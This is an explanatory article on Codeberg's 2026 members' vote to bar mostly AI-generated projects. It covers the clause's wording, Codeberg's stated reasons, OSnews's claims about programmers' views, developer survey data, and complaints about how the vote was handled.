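# The developer debate over Codeberg's ban on mostly AI-generated projects

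## Codeberg, the members' vote and the new rule

Codeberg is a website where programmers store free software and develop it together. In July 2026 the members of the Berlin association that runs the site voted 358 to 144 to bar projects made up mostly of AI-written code. The decision started an argument among software developers, many of whom now use AI tools, about the purpose of a shared site for free software and which projects it should host.

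Programmers call such a site a forge. A forge hosts a program's source code, the text that programmers write and edit, along with an issue tracker for bug reports and requests, pages for reviewing code, and release files for users to download. Codeberg, like most forges, builds on Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. Each project keeps its code and the code's history in a Git repository. Someone who wants to change another person's project sends a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can discuss, accept or refuse. Forges often also provide computing time for CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), in which the host's machines automatically build and test the program after each change and sometimes publish a new release. The host pays for the processor time and the disk space.

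The AI tools in dispute use large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, including source code, and generate text and code on request. A programmer may ask an LLM for a single function and paste it in. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, does much more of the work. Its LLM writes code, runs it, reads the errors and revises the code over many steps. "Vibe coding" is the popular name for making software by prompting an LLM while reading little or none of the resulting code. Someone who runs a coding agent all day but checks every line is not vibe coding in that sense, and this distinction matters for the new rule.

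### A forge that belongs to its members

Codeberg e.V. is an *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association under German law. Its documentation presents the site as a non-commercial alternative to GitHub, the dominant forge, which Microsoft owns. Codeberg objects that millions of volunteers write free software and then hand it to closed commercial platforms whose plans they can neither see nor control. (Free software, often abbreviated FLOSS for "free/libre and open-source software", is software that anyone may use, study, change and share.) Codeberg runs on Forgejo, a free forge program that anyone can install on their own server. Codeberg's documentation points people who do not like Codeberg to other Forgejo sites and to SourceHut, a small for-profit forge.

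The association started small, spending about €300 in 2019. By 2026, when Codeberg first published a budget, it had 1,691 paying members and no large sponsor or investor. In a letter to its members in late 2025, Codeberg reported more than 300,000 repositories, 200,000 registered accounts, three servers and two part-time employees. Of the association's 1,208 members at that point, 786 could vote, 415 were supporting members, who pay but have no vote, and seven were honorary members. Companies can join only as supporting members.

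The members meet in an assembly once a year. Every two years they elect a presidium of up to eight people, which sets the association's direction and carries out the assembly's decisions. The presidium appoints an executive board of up to three people to handle daily business. Accounts are free and don't require membership, so a programmer can keep projects on Codeberg for years without any say in its rules.

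Codeberg already restricted which projects it would host before 2026. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that public work must carry a free licence, and that private storage is limited to 100 MB for people who contribute to free software. Projects that want more than 750 MiB of Git storage, or a large amount of CI/CD time, have to ask first, and Codeberg does not sell exceptions. These rules concern a project's licence, purpose and size. The 2026 rule added a test of how the code was produced.

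Part of Codeberg's recent growth came from projects that left GitHub, several of them partly because of AI. The best known is the programming language Zig. In the Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025), Zig's creator Andrew Kelley complained chiefly about neglect. GitHub's CI/CD service, Actions, had begun to pick jobs seemingly at random, and the backlog grew so long that even changes to Zig's main branch went unchecked. Kelley linked the decline to the management's push for AI. He also expected the move to reduce violations of Zig's ban on LLM-generated contributions, some of which he blamed on a GitHub feature that invites users to file bug reports with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Around the same time, the founder of the web browser Dillo set up a copy of the project on Codeberg and objected to GitHub's focus on LLMs. Gentoo, a Linux distribution,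 announced its presence on Codeberg in February 2026 and gave GitHub's attempts to force Copilot on its users as a reason.

### From proposal to result

Codeberg keeps its Terms of Use in a public repository, where people propose amendments as pull requests. The proposal to prohibit AI-written projects (the AI clause) dates from 29 June 2026. The title included the disparaging term "LLM-extrusions". A proposal against cryptocurrency projects followed on 2 July. Both went to the annual assembly, where, by one voting member's account, each got a short presentation and a few minutes for questions. Members then received ballots by e-mail and had 14 days to agree, disagree or abstain.

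Voting closed on 22 July, and the result appeared under the pull request the same day. Thom Holwerda of the technology site OSnews also reported it that day in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* (Holwerda, 2026), putting the share of Codeberg's members in favour at "over 70%". On 23 July Codeberg announced the outcome on its blog, where it explained its reasons at length and gave some first remarks on how it would apply the rule.

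The count was 358 for, 144 against and 14 abstentions. How large a majority that is depends on the base:

| Base | Number of members | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no votes | 502 | 71% |
| All ballots, abstentions included | 516 | 69% |
| All active members, at 50% turnout | about 1,030 | about 35% |

Holwerda's figure is therefore right as a share of the members who voted yes or no, but too high as a share of the whole membership. The last row is an estimate because Codeberg gave the turnout only as "around 50%" of active members, the ones with a vote. The yes votes would be 31% of the electorate if turnout was 45%, and 38% if it was 55%. About 14% of the electorate voted no. This turnout is not unusual for a postal or online ballot in a voluntary association, and Codeberg called it high. People who use the site without belonging to the association could not vote, which some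 of them resented.

### The promise not to train AI

Members decided on a second, much less contentious AI motion in the same period. It commits Codeberg not to use the code or data of projects and users to train generative AI tools such as LLMs. The association's privacy policy already suggested this, and OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a Linux news site, remarked that Codeberg was never likely to do so. The motion also states a belief that these technologies are "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". This puts the association on record against LLMs in free software generally, including uses that the AI clause does not restrict.

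The motion binds only Codeberg and its own services, but some reports overstated its promise. *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* (Posch, 2026) described it as a decision that nobody should scrape project code for use in LLMs. Codeberg relies on technical defences against outside companies that send automated programs to copy public code.

### The wording of the AI clause

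The new rule is point 2.7 of Codeberg's Terms of Use, according to It's FOSS in *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI With Community Backing*. Borisov's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* quotes it in full. The clause forbids users to share "projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, such as Claude and OpenAI Codex. Its stated reasons are that these projects have an "unclear copyright status" and few safeguards against harmful code.

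The clause cites older rules in the same list for both reasons. For copyright, it cites, among others, the first rule, which requires public repositories to carry a free licence. A licence is permission from the copyright holder, so doubt about who holds the copyright, or whether anyone does, also casts doubt on the licence. For harmful code, it cites the fifth rule. Read this way, the AI clause looks like an application of duties that every Codeberg user already had. Most of the 23 July announcement instead concerns the cost of hardware, the load on the servers and the damage to collaboration, none of which the clause mentions.

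The clause applies to projects as a whole. Developers may still ask an LLM for help with a function, a test or a translation, and maintainers may still accept pull requests that contain generated code, as long as the project does not become mostly generated. Borisov stressed that the clause does not ban AI assistance. The clause also does not restrict what a project is about, so its wording does not cover a hand-written program that calls an LLM.

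Borisov noticed that the clause has no exception for generated code that a person has since reviewed, tested and understood. The ballot question referred to disallowing "vibe-coded" projects, and Codeberg used the same word in its announcement. That term doesn't usually cover the work of a careful programmer who directs a coding agent and reads all of its output, but the clause forbids such a project if the agent wrote most of the code. The clause also doesn't define "mostly".

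### The informal guidelines

Codeberg tried to address the obvious worries in its announcement. It acknowledged that many developers had started using LLMs, some for specific tasks and others so heavily that they rarely write code by hand, and said it had no easy answer for them. It offered three groups of "early, but informal guidelines".

| What Codeberg expected | Cases it listed |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that cares for the software; projects with a significant history from before LLMs; projects whose maintainers accepted generated contributions, knowingly or not, but which otherwise make no heavy use of LLMs |
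| Discouraged, but probably tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources; specific tools and custom scripts that would hardly find a community in any case |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that LLM agents create autonomously; projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs; projects that take up far more storage or CI/CD than the people involved could have generated by hand; projects closely tied to the LLM ecosystem, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs; users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them |

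The clause applies based on the share of generated code, while most of the cases in these guidelines depend on whether a project has a community, how old it is and how much it costs to host. A small script written entirely by an LLM breaks the clause, yet Codeberg expected to tolerate it. An old and popular program whose maintainers now rely on coding agents is harder to place, because its community and pre-LLM history put it in the first group, while its maintainers' heavy use of LLMs puts it in the third. Codeberg did not say which consideration would prevail. The last case in the table concerns the conduct of individual users, which the clause does not mention.

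In July 2026, the practical risk to projects on the site was smaller than the clause alone suggested. Codeberg promised not to carry out a mass deletion within days. Its moderators would not compile a complete list of offending repositories, and it would not spend significant time or money on automatic scanning. Even the owners of projects in the third group did not need to move right away. Codeberg described the change as a "strong signal" about its mission, and the moderators were to work out how to apply it from cases like those in the table.

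However, developers could not count on that leniency, because the guidelines are in a blog post and are not part of the Terms of Use. A moderator could remove a tolerated script without breaking the terms, and its owner could cite only a statement that Codeberg had called informal.

### The cryptocurrency clause and the months after the vote

The cryptocurrency proposal also passed, and the dispute over its wording led to the only other official comment that touches on enforcement. The new text prohibits content that harms Codeberg's reputation, "such as cryptocurrency related projects". Participants in a forum thread, *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, pointed out that this text appears under a rule against hate and incitement to violence, where few readers would look for it. Developers objected in comments on the pull request that the phrase could cover ordinary cryptographic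 libraries or a student's blockchain experiment. A copy of that discussion survives in traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*.

One participant there read the cryptocurrency clause narrowly, as covering only projects that actually harm Codeberg's reputation, for example by defrauding people. The same comment predicted that there would be no purge of cryptocurrency or AI projects, because banning a project takes more work than leaving it alone, and that people would decide case by case about "the worst and most obvious offenders". The presidium then locked the thread, citing an influx of users from other sites, and referred readers to this comment for the interpretation of the cryptocurrency clause. It added that any member who disliked the change could propose reversing it at the next assembly. Opponents of the AI clause can do the same. The presidium endorsed the comment only on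 cryptocurrency, so the prediction about AI projects remains one commenter's expectation, though a plausible one given what Codeberg had announced.

Codeberg appears to have published nothing on how it applies the AI clause since its July announcement, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*. That announcement was still the newest post on the association's blog on 24 October 2026. By early December, no later official guidance or documented removal of a project under the clause was known. Moderators may have acted without public notice, since they can contact repository owners privately. The rule's effect on the projects Codeberg hosts is therefore unknown.

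The decision had consequences elsewhere within weeks. Helium, a web browser project, removed its repository mirrors (synchronised copies) from Codeberg in August, as Sudhanshu K (2026) reported in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*. On 27 August SourceHut, one of the alternatives that Codeberg's documentation recommends, announced that it would also change its terms of service to restrict LLMs. SourceHut (2026) mentioned Codeberg's decision at the start of its announcement and said it had been considering such limits for some time.

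## Codeberg's own case for the ban

The AI clause gives two reasons for the ban, copyright and harmful code. In Codeberg's post of 23 July, Bastian Greshake Tzovaras and two members of the association's executive board, Otto Richter and William Zijl, defended it on much broader grounds. They wrote one sentence about copyright, which concerned copyleft licences, and nothing about harmful code. Their post came after the ballot, so it shows how a few insiders understood the decision. Nobody knows which of their reasons persuaded the 358 members who voted yes.

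Codeberg's post also covered much more than hosting. In a forum thread that Kissaki opened, the commenter litchralee thought the post both announced the rule and set out Codeberg's whole position on LLMs, as fair warning that members might propose further measures. Greshake Tzovaras republished a shortened version on a personal blog, explaining that its core argument was general enough to keep there.

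### The argument in outline

Put in order and in its strongest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies push part of their costs onto people who do not use their products. Codeberg pays through heavier server load and dearer hardware.
2. This makes Codeberg's disks, build machines and staff time scarcer. Donors pay for them in order to support free software.
3. Some people who work with LLMs use as much of these resources as a large community would, although they work alone and have almost no users.
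4. Free software is valuable because people share, maintain and improve programs together. A single-use program that an LLM generated and nobody maintains adds very little.
5. Heavy use of LLMs also wears down trust between contributors. Collaboration then pays less, and more people generate their own tools.
6. Codeberg should therefore spend its donated resources on human collaboration, and decline to host projects that are mostly generated.

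The conclusion also depends on a premise the three writers left unstated, that being "mostly generated" is a good enough sign that a project has no community and no committed maintainer. There is a practical case for relying on this sign, since an association with two part-time employees cannot judge the worth of 300,000 repositories one by one, and its informal guidelines let it make exceptions when the sign is wrong. But some people maintain generated programs carefully and have users who depend on them, and the argument is weaker the more common such people are.

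### Crawlers and hardware

Companies that train LLMs collect source code with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Anyone can copy a whole Codeberg project, including its history, with a single Git command, but the crawlers open every page they can reach. These pages include every filtered view of an issue list and every file at each point in the project's history, even if the file never changed. Many of these requests trigger database queries that take a lot of computation. The site slows down, and administrators spend their time building defences that sometimes hinder legitimate users.

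Generated projects do not cause the crawler problem. Crawlers collect hand-written code too, and they would keep coming even if Codeberg removed every generated repository. One remedy, suggested by Kissaki, is to show visitors without an account only the current code and the released versions.

AI companies' demand for memory and storage has also made hardware more expensive. Codeberg says the price of one type of drive rose about fivefold in a few years. Codeberg owns its servers, so higher cloud rents do not affect it directly, but it pays more whenever it replaces or adds a disk. The three writers conceded that Codeberg might be able to afford this, but complained that the money could then not go towards improving the service. It's FOSS was more worried, and approved of the ban because a small host that is growing quickly "can't risk cost overruns".

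Excluding generated projects can reduce the number of disks Codeberg needs, but not the price of each disk, so the hardware argument depends on the claim that these projects waste a lot of space and computing time.

### The development team of none

Codeberg made that claim under the heading "The development team of none". The three wrote that a programmer who uses an LLM can build and use resources at the pace of a large team while working alone with "a statistical machine that turns energy into code". Codeberg described projects with constant changes, heavy automatic testing and large, frequent releases, and said some seemed to support more platforms than they had users. Some projects with a single developer and virtually no users used at least as many resources as Codeberg's largest community projects. The three called them "ghost projects" and thought it unreasonable to spend donations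 on them.

CI/CD helps to explain how one person can use so many computing resources. In a typical setup, every change triggers a build for each supported platform, so a project with 30 changes a day and six platforms would start 180 builds a day. A lone developer writing code by hand rarely made that many changes, because there were only so many hours in a working day. Codeberg's informal guidelines still use this old limit as a benchmark.

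SourceHut described the same pattern on its own forge. Vibe-coded projects there tended to have needlessly complex CI configurations, larger codebases and very frequent changes, which could lead to outages. Their owners often abandoned them. Because two hosts reported the same experience, it is credible that such projects exist. Neither host said in its announcement how many such projects it had or how much of its load they caused, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

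A commenter on the news site Slashdot, responding to Posch's report, found Codeberg's reasoning "a bit off", because one attraction of LLMs is being able to run a larger project without first finding a community. The same commenter saw no reason for Codeberg to pay for anyone else's builds. Together, these views expose a gap in Codeberg's argument, because heavy use of resources is a reason to limit that use, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

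Codeberg already had limits on resource use. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it reserves the right to refuse service to projects whose resource use it considers unreasonable. It had also stopped offering automatic mirrors of repositories on other sites, because people who tried Codeberg and left did not delete their mirrors, which kept using disk space and traffic. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who criticised the ban, argued that if Codeberg objects to spam and excessive consumption, it should write rules against those. A rule against generated code needs a further reason for Codeberg to value such code less than other code.

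### Free software as collaboration

The three writers based that reason on their view of free software as "a social phenomenon centered on collaboration", which depends on people sharing and learning from each other. The usual legal definition concerns what a licence lets other people do. Even a tiny tool can start a collaboration if a stranger finds it, fixes a bug and sends back the fix. Someone who can generate a similar tool in minutes has less reason to look for the existing one. The amount of public code then grows, but much of it is generated and nobody maintains it. In Codeberg's view, sharing the result of a prompt and calling it free software "does not make the world a better place".

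This asks more of users than Codeberg did a year earlier, when its late 2025 letter to members asked users to give something back by letting others reuse, adapt and extend their work. A generated program with a valid free licence would meet that request. In the same letter, Codeberg announced that its Terms of Use would officially allow personal websites, books and conference slides, few of which attract collaborators. Its documentation also describes the association's mission as providing a platform for "creating, archiving, and preserving code", which could include code that nobody is working on.

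A supporter of the ban could reply that slides cost almost nothing to store and that a person cared enough to make them, though volume is a better argument. Forges have always held plenty of hand-written projects that nobody uses, but the effort of writing them limited their number. When a program takes minutes to generate, unmaintained projects can come to outnumber maintained ones, and people looking for reliable software have to sort through them all. That would explain why Codeberg wrote that single-use software would "pollute our FLOSS commons", even though one abandoned program does almost no harm. This is a plausible worry about the future, but Codeberg offered no evidence of how far it had already come true.

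### Trust between contributors

An LLM can produce a plausible pull request much faster than a maintainer can review it. Codeberg reported that maintainers were receiving many careless generated contributions, often from people who meant well. The three writers described a vicious cycle. Maintainers become suspicious, and some people who did careful work by hand are accused of using an LLM. Other contributors instruct their LLMs to avoid telltale patterns, so reviewers search even harder for signs of generated text. Each contribution then takes more time and goodwill from both sides. Fewer people contribute, more of them generate a private tool instead, and the next project has fewer potential contributors.

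If they are right, this is the most serious problem in the post, because it also harms projects that use no AI. But the AI clause does little about it, because most of the friction arises in pull requests and bug reports, and maintainers on Codeberg may still accept generated ones. SourceHut's rule fits this concern better because, for new projects from 10 September 2026, it bars using LLMs to write tickets and e-mails as well as code.

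Codeberg's clause might still help indirectly, if visitors come to expect that a person is responsible for each project on the site. One participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a thread on a forum for Zig programmers, expected the rule to keep most vibe-coded projects away without enforcement. Another doubted that it would change much, because people who choose Codeberg already tend to avoid AI. The clause could also make matters worse by giving developers who fear removal a reason to hide their use of AI, one of the habits that Codeberg blamed for the loss of trust.

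### Which reasons support the AI clause

Several of Codeberg's reasons concern the wider effects of AI more than anything stored on its servers. The three writers objected that data centres raise electricity and water prices for nearby residents and cause noise and air pollution. In Frankfurt, they wrote, data centres use 40% of the local electricity, and their operators want to meet rising demand with fossil fuels. (That figure covers all data centres, and the city was an internet hub long before LLMs.) They also worried that more expensive chips make computers and phones less affordable, and that small charities, co-operatives and research projects will struggle to pay for hosting.

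| Reason | Who causes the problem | Effect of excluding mostly generated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers overload the servers | AI companies | None, since crawlers also collect hand-written code |
| Drives and memory cost more | AI companies | None on prices, but Codeberg may need fewer drives |
| Data centres use energy and water; devices cost more | AI companies and data-centre operators | Negligible, except as a protest |
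| Some projects use too much storage and CI/CD | Some of Codeberg's users | Direct, though limits on resources would also work |
| Nobody maintains single-use code | People who publish it | Direct |
| Careless contributions reduce trust | Contributors throughout free software | Small, since generated pull requests remain allowed |

Only the argument about single-use code could by itself justify the AI clause, and only for someone who accepts that a mostly generated project usually has no community. The argument about resources supports a limit on resource use instead. OMG! Ubuntu presented the post chiefly as an economic case and contrasted it with a recent policy at Flathub, a Linux app store, that aimed to spare volunteer reviewers a flood of automated submissions. That reading leaves out the argument about single-use code, which fits Codeberg's rule best.

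Codeberg's "mostly" makes more sense as an attempt to separate projects with people behind them from those without than as a boycott of the AI industry, though someone could support the clause for that reason too. A boycott would call for a different rule. An experienced programmer who generates 40% of a large project may use far more energy than a beginner who generates one small script, yet the clause permits the project and forbids the script. SourceHut, which wrote that its reasons were "more about politics and ethics than anything else", with the climate as its biggest concern, was more consistent because it restricted even partial use of LLMs in writing code.

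### Rejecting both training and output

Posch connected the two AI motions in Hackaday, a magazine for hardware and software hobbyists. She argued that a host that disallows scraping for LLMs is consistent if it also disallows LLM-generated code. Her premise overstates the first motion, which binds only Codeberg.

The argument is stronger if it starts from an objection to how companies build these models. SourceHut says these companies take open-source code by force, disregard its licences and charge rent for reworked versions of it. A host that believes this has a reason to refuse the models' output, much as a shop that condemns poaching has a reason not to sell ivory. But someone may oppose crawlers only because they overload servers, and that objection has no bearing on whether a generated program belongs on a forge. Posch's argument also supports a stricter rule than the one Codeberg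 adopted, since a project that is one-third generated contains the same kind of code.

### The freedom to choose what to host

Some supporters think Codeberg needs no proof that the ban will work. They appeal to people's freedom of association, their right to choose whom they join with and why. In a social media discussion with the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects, one participant complained that programmers care about free speech and copyright but ignore this freedom. The participant was defending individual projects that turn away LLM contributions: "Our projects are collections of people. LLMs are not."

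Extending this argument from a project to a forge requires a further step, because most people with a Codeberg account never joined the association. Still, Codeberg e.V. is plainly an association. Members and donors pay for the servers, active members vote on the budget, and outsiders have no claim on the money. The association has always set conditions on what it hosts. It refuses to host proprietary software even for payment, arguing that becoming a "general-purpose code forge" would hurt its community and could endanger its non-profit status.

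People Codeberg turns away can also go elsewhere. In its documentation, Codeberg recommends Disroot, another community with a public Forgejo site, and describes moving between Forgejo sites as easy. A Slashdot commenter invited critics to copy Codeberg's model and start their own donation-funded host, at home if necessary. In the Zig forum thread, someone said that anyone who can pay for an LLM can also pay for a server to run Forgejo.

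This is a good argument that Codeberg may exclude generated projects, but not that it should, since the same freedom would cover a vote to exclude every program written in Java. Leaving is also harder on a project than the argument implies. Code is easy to move, but contributors and users may not follow, and Codeberg's documentation lists its "vivid, vibrant community" first among the reasons to prefer it to other Forgejo sites. The choice of hosts shrank further when SourceHut adopted its restrictions. SourceHut advised the projects it was turning away to run their own servers or find another community host, and added that they might look favourably on GitHub.

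## OSnews's approval, and whom the vote speaks for

Codeberg's members could pass the AI clause on their own, but some supporters took the result as a sign of what programmers in general think about AI. Thom Holwerda made this claim on OSnews the day voting closed, before Codeberg had published its reasons.

### Programmers as artists

The result did not surprise Holwerda. He wrote that programming is "a form of artistic expression" like writing, painting or composing. He thought it "safe to say" that writers, painters and composers oppose AI, and found it natural that programmers feel the same. He added that in poll after poll a majority, usually well over 70 to 80%, opposes AI.

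Some OSnews commenters had treated Holwerda's views on AI as extreme. He replied that he was only voicing what most people feel, and that he could speak freely because he had no boss to please, no promotion to win and no layoff to fear. He cited an article by Nikhil Suresh on how "AI mania" harms decision-making to show how valuable that freedom is. He ended by saying that the vast majority of people "really hate" AI and that anyone who does not accept this will be left behind, a warning AI enthusiasts often give to sceptics.

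Holwerda gave no evidence about artists, and his comparison fits some programmers better than others. People who write free software as a hobby may enjoy the writing itself, so a tool that does it for them would spoil the hobby, while someone who maintains an employer's payroll system may be glad to hand over that work. The comparison may help explain a vote among people who care about free software, but it is a weak guide to the whole profession.

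He also overstates how many people backed the decision. His figure of "over 70% of Codeberg members" counts only members who voted. In his headline, he credits Codeberg's "programmer user base" with the decision, which is a bigger overstatement, because members cast fewer than three ballots for every thousand registered accounts.

Holwerda also called the decision a "complete ban" on slopcoded projects, his hostile word for generated software. That is defensible if "slopcoded" means "mostly generated". But then the vote is weak evidence of what members think about AI in general, because a member can vote against hosting mostly generated projects and still use an LLM every day.

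### What OSnews readers replied

Alfman, a reader, made this objection under the article, noting that the clause does not ban coding assistants. Alfman did not object to banning projects made with little thought by people who did not understand the code, nor to developers working through a problem with an AI tool. Someone with both views could have voted yes without opposing AI as such.

Alfman's broader complaint was that a plain question about whether AI is good or bad cannot capture people's views, because they judge AI one use at a time. In Alfman's view, most people like assistants that answer questions and find bugs, but dislike spam, generated videos and data centres near their homes. Alfman put cancer screening and aids for blind or deaf people in a separate category. Alfman disliked the bad uses more than they liked the good ones. A person like that might tell a pollster that they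 view AI negatively while approving of AI help with code.

Another reader, jchildrose, challenged the comparison with art by arguing that working with an LLM can be creative too, if the person understands what both they and the LLM are doing. jchildrose also likened Holwerda to system administrators who dismissed virtual machines and cloud services and then "got left behind". That comparison is weaker because it includes only technologies that succeeded, and even a successful technology may not belong on every host. The reader conceded that some generated work is slop, and wanted critics to press for attribution, privacy and accountability instead of hoping that AI will go away.

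The last commenter on OSnews found Codeberg's stance reasonable and suggested that people who love AI use GitHub. This defence of the ban would hold even if only a small minority of programmers shared the view of Codeberg's members.

### Who Codeberg's voters are

They may well be a minority, because Codeberg's voters differ from other programmers. Voting requires an active membership, which costs at least €24 a year and which Codeberg describes on its membership page as intended for active contributors to free software. Anyone can use the site without paying, so the people who join usually want to support a non-commercial forge. Some projects came to Codeberg partly to get away from GitHub's AI features, and people who share that motive are probably more common among its members than among programmers in general.

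Only about half of these members then voted. People with strong opinions are more likely to respond to a ballot e-mail, but this could have raised turnout among both opponents and enthusiasts, so its effect on the result is hard to guess.

Votes were anonymous, according to the voting e-mail, which one member copied into an online discussion. Unlike in conversations at work, nobody had to worry about an employer's reaction, which was Holwerda's concern. The result is therefore good evidence of what the voting members wanted for Codeberg, but poor evidence about programmers who never considered joining.

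Holwerda could have found better support in the other AI motion, which comes much closer to opposing AI as such because it declares LLMs incompatible with responsible work on free software. But that motion also promised not to train AI on users' code, so members who cared only about that promise had good reason to vote yes. In its announcement, Codeberg called the AI clause the more controversial of the two and gave no vote count for the other motion.

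### The poll behind "70 to 80%"

Holwerda linked his figure to an article in the technology magazine Futurism about an NBC News poll. The poll asked registered voters in the United States whether they felt positive, neutral or negative about AI, and about politicians, parties and other subjects. Futurism's *You're Gonna Be Unpopular* reported that 46% of the 1,000 respondents viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* adds that 27% were neutral.

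The poll therefore found dislike well short of 70%. Sampling error for 1,000 people is about three percentage points either way, too little to explain the gap. Leaving out the neutral respondents raises the negative share only to 64%. Adding the 27% who were neutral to the 46% who were negative gives 73%, which is within Holwerda's range. That sum would count indifference as hatred, though Holwerda did not say how he arrived at his number.

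He was right that AI is unpopular with Americans. In the same NBC poll, only Iran and the Democratic Party had worse net ratings (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). A Quinnipiac poll published on 30 March 2026 found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg, 2026, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*). By May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a growing backlash over jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the wealthy getting richer.

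Codeberg raised some of these worries too, which may help explain why its members and the wider public share a dislike of the AI industry. But few registered voters write software, so Holwerda needed the comparison with artists to argue that programmers share the voters' views. Surveys of programmers suggest the opposite.

### What programmers say in surveys

The largest of these surveys come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about their attitude to AI tools at work, 62% were favourable, 15% neutral and about 22% unfavourable. The unfavourable share is less than half the negative share in the NBC poll. The two questions differ, since a programmer can like a coding tool and dislike what AI does to schools or electricity bills, but these results don't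 support Holwerda's claim that programmers overwhelmingly oppose AI.

Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Developers mostly use AI to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to look for bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. These results are consistent with Alfman's point that people accept some uses of AI and avoid others.

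The trend over several years is less flattering to AI than the 2026 figures alone. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) traces the growth in use up to 2025, and Tech.co's *Survey* has the earlier figures on favour:

| Year | Respondents using AI tools | Respondents favourable to AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% |
| 2026 | Not comparable, because the question changed | 62% |

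Between 2023 and 2025, AI use rose by 35 points while favourable opinion of it fell by 17. Employers pushing reluctant staff to use AI could explain this, so Holwerda's remark about pressure at work deserves some weight. The early users may also have been enthusiasts, with more doubtful colleagues starting later. Most respondents still viewed AI favourably, and the decline stopped in 2026.

Trust is lower than use. In the 2025 survey, which had over 49,000 responses, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% did not trust the accuracy of the output, as Stack Overflow (2025) announced. About a third did trust it. A year later, Stack Overflow reported that more than 87% had some level of trust and called this a huge increase. Much of the jump probably comes from a new set of answers, which let people say under what conditions they trust AI:

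| Answer in 2026 (14,304 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 1% |

Someone who trusts only what they can check may well have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy. The new answers also suggest how a programmer could like AI tools, use them every day and still support Codeberg's rule. The user of a coding agent can check its output, but a stranger who downloads the finished program often cannot tell whether anyone did. None of these figures shows how programmers in general would have voted on the rule.

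Stack Overflow's respondents are self-selected too. The company recruited people for its 2025 survey mainly through its own channels, where its most engaged users were more likely to see it (Waters, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives a similar warning and notes that the 2026 question about use referred specifically to respondents' role at work. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in AI, since it licenses its archive of answers to improve AI systems. A smaller survey, the 2026 State of Web Dev AI, covered 7,258 developers but cannot correct for self-selection. Its organisers warned that people who already use AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it (announcement reproduced in beSpacific, *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

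Fewer than half of Stack Overflow's 2026 responses included an answer on attitudes to AI, which adds further doubt. Even if everyone who left the question blank were hostile, which is implausible, the unfavourable share would rise from 22% to 63%, still below Holwerda's range of 70 to 80%. This calculation leaves out programmers who never opened the survey, but for Holwerda's range to hold across the profession, Stack Overflow would have to have missed an enormous number of AI's opponents.

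### The users who could not vote

The difference between Codeberg's members and its users also led to a complaint about procedure. In *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, マリウス (Marius), a blogger who writes all their code by hand, described learning of the new terms from a banner on the site when the matter was already settled. Neither the AI clause nor the cryptocurrency clause affected any of the blogger's projects, but they objected that Codeberg had not told ordinary users it was considering a change. They wanted the banner earlier, with a link to a discussion or a poll, and planned to move to their own server.

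Codeberg says its annual assembly discusses proposals live before the vote, but one member who attended remembered a session for clarifying a text that was already final. The member had wanted to know whether generated projects really strained the servers, the main practical argument for the clause, but phrased the question badly and got an answer about crawlers. If this account is right, at least one person voted without an answer to that question. The member did not know how many people attended and how many only received a ballot by e-mail.

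The same member said that comments on the pull request would have allowed a more orderly debate. After the result appeared, users from outside the association asked questions there, and Codeberg closed the discussion and sent them to a chat room. The closure came too late to change the vote, but it made it harder for users to get lasting, public answers about how the rule would apply to their projects when Codeberg had offered only informal guidelines.

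Theo Browne, a programmer who makes videos about software, objected to the secrecy of the earlier deliberations. He had moved to Codeberg a few weeks before the vote and donated thousands of dollars, but a donation does not come with a vote. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a written summary of his video, members debated policy in a forum he could not read. A member of the presidium compared these private debates to an author's unpublished draft or a lawmaker's unfinished bill. Browne thought the comparison did not suit an organisation devoted to openness, and pointed out that Linux developers argue about their policies on public mailing lists.

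Codeberg replied that its volunteers lack the capacity to publish every discussion as it happens, and that anyone who wants influence can join cheaply. Browne said he would apply. Joining could make a difference, because about 215 more votes against the clause would have defeated it, or roughly one for every 930 registered accounts. But joining helps mainly with future decisions, since someone who hears of a rule only after the vote must wait until the next assembly to challenge it.

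Anyone watching the public repository that holds Codeberg's terms had about nine days to read the proposal before voting began, but few users of a website do that. Codeberg evidently had a way to reach its users, because it announced the outcome with a banner. An earlier banner would have taken little effort, and Codeberg could have posted one without giving non-members a vote.

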